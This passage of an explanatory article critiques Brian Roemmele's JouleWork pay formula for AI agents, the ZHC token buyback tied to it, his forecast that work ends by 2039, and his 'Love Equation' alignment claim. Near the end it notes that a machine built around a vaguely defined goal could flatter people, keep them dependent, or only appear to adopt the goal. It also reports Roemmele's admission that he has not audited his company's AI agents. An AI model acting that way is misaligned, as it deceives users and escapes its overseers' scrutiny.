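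His company's most original feature is its pay system. Roemmele, in *Thermodynamic Wages in Autonomous AI Economies*, proposes to pay AI agents in a unit called JouleWork, or JW, based on their energy use and the quality of their output. He says this avoids the bias in human judgments of what work is worth. Roemmele, in *JouleWork Robotics A Thermodynamic Framework for Wage Calculation in Embodied AI*, gives the formula:

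JW = E × κ × W

Here E is the energy the agent used, in joules. κ (kappa) is a correction for the efficiency of the hardware, usually between 0.5 and 2, according to The Deep Dive (2026), a podcast discussion of the wage paper. W is a score for the amount and quality of the work. An agent that used 1,000 joules, with κ at 1.2 and W at 0.5, would earn 600 JW.

Using more energy for the same work raises an agent's pay. Suppose two agents do equally good work, one with 1,000 joules and the other with 250. If κ is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, the first earns 1,000 JW and the more efficient one earns only 500. To pay them equally, the efficient agent's κ would have to be 4, which exactly cancels the difference in energy, so that pay depends only on W. Somebody still has to choose W, which brings back the human judgment that Roemmele wanted to remove.

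He bases the scheme on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. The physics is sound, but today's chips use far more energy than that minimum, and the cost of producing something doesn't determine its value to a customer.

Roemmele reported that 30 agents had earned 62.62 million JW and that the system had dismissed one of them for poor performance. The Deep Dive's hosts gave the exchange rate as about $0.0000000417 per joule, the price of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. If one JW is worth one joule, the agents earned a total of $2.61 at that rate. The hosts put the total between $6,262 and $62,620, at least 2,400 times as much. They attributed the wide range to κ, which could not account for such a gap.

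The error matters because the agents' wages would determine how much the company spent on a cryptocurrency token called ZHC. Under the proposal, the company would use its revenue to buy tokens worth as much as the wages and then destroy them, making the remaining tokens scarcer and perhaps more valuable. In the hosts' example, about $31,000 bought 3% of the billion tokens and was expected to raise the price by 10 to 15%. With $2.61, the company could buy about 2,600 tokens, far too few to affect the price. According to the hosts, Roemmele said he had not invested in the token or helped create it.

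The hosts compared his paper to the one that introduced Bitcoin, and vouched for him by saying he was active on the Bitcoin Talk forum when that paper came out, but the forum opened more than a year later. The hosts may be AI-generated, because Google's NotebookLM produces two-voice discussions of uploaded documents in the same style, called "Deep Dives". Their enthusiasm shouldn't count as an independent review.

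### The end of work

In 2023 Roemmele told Future Commerce's listeners that AI was a tool and would not replace them. "The spreadsheet didn't fire the accountant," he said. He had changed his mind by Christmas Eve 2025, when he began a series of articles called "You Have 5000 Days". He predicted that by September 2039 people would no longer need to work to live. He called the years until then the "Abundance Interregnum" and expected them to be painful.

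Much of the series is about coping with job loss. Roemmele applied Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief to losing a career, and used Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* as a warning and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels as a hopeful model. *Brian Roemmele on Scott* (2026), a blog summary of the fourth part, describes his use of "reframing", a technique promoted by the cartoonist Scott Adams, to teach readers to treat job loss as an opportunity and anxiety as an alert.

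This may help people who have savings or a new job to go to, but it doesn't explain how everyone else would pay rent. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* accepts that automation has raised average wages for two centuries, but notes that earlier machines took over only some tasks. If AI could do every job, including physical ones, people would have to compete with AI workers that companies could copy cheaply, and their wages could fall below what they need to live. People who owned no part of the economy could then be poor even if it produced plenty. Whether they benefit from the abundance Roemmele describes therefore depends on who owns the machines and how governments share the proceeds, and reframing doesn't settle either question.

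He gave no calculation for the 5,000 days when he introduced the series. He wrote that AI progress was "scheduled to 100x accelerate", but also that even the people building it had no real idea how things would turn out. If they had no idea, a forecast to a tenth of a year is far too precise.

Roemmele does not expect AI to destroy humanity, and rejects the idea of a "terminator-style robot takeover". He says he solved the alignment problem (how to get AI to act as people would want) one night in 1978, while thinking about alien intelligence. His answer, the "Love Equation", starts from the claim that every deliberate act by anything capable of choice is an attempt to give or receive love.

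It is hard to imagine an act that would disprove this, since one can describe even a theft as a search for love. Engineers also couldn't build a machine around it without a definition of love that the machine could apply to new situations, and a careless definition could lead it to flatter people or keep them dependent. Researchers would then have to check that the machine had adopted the goal and was not just talking as if it had. Roemmele wrote that the local models supervising his Zero-Human Company used the equation and that he would trust his life to it. In the same post he admitted that he had "yet to fully audit" what the company's AI had been doing.
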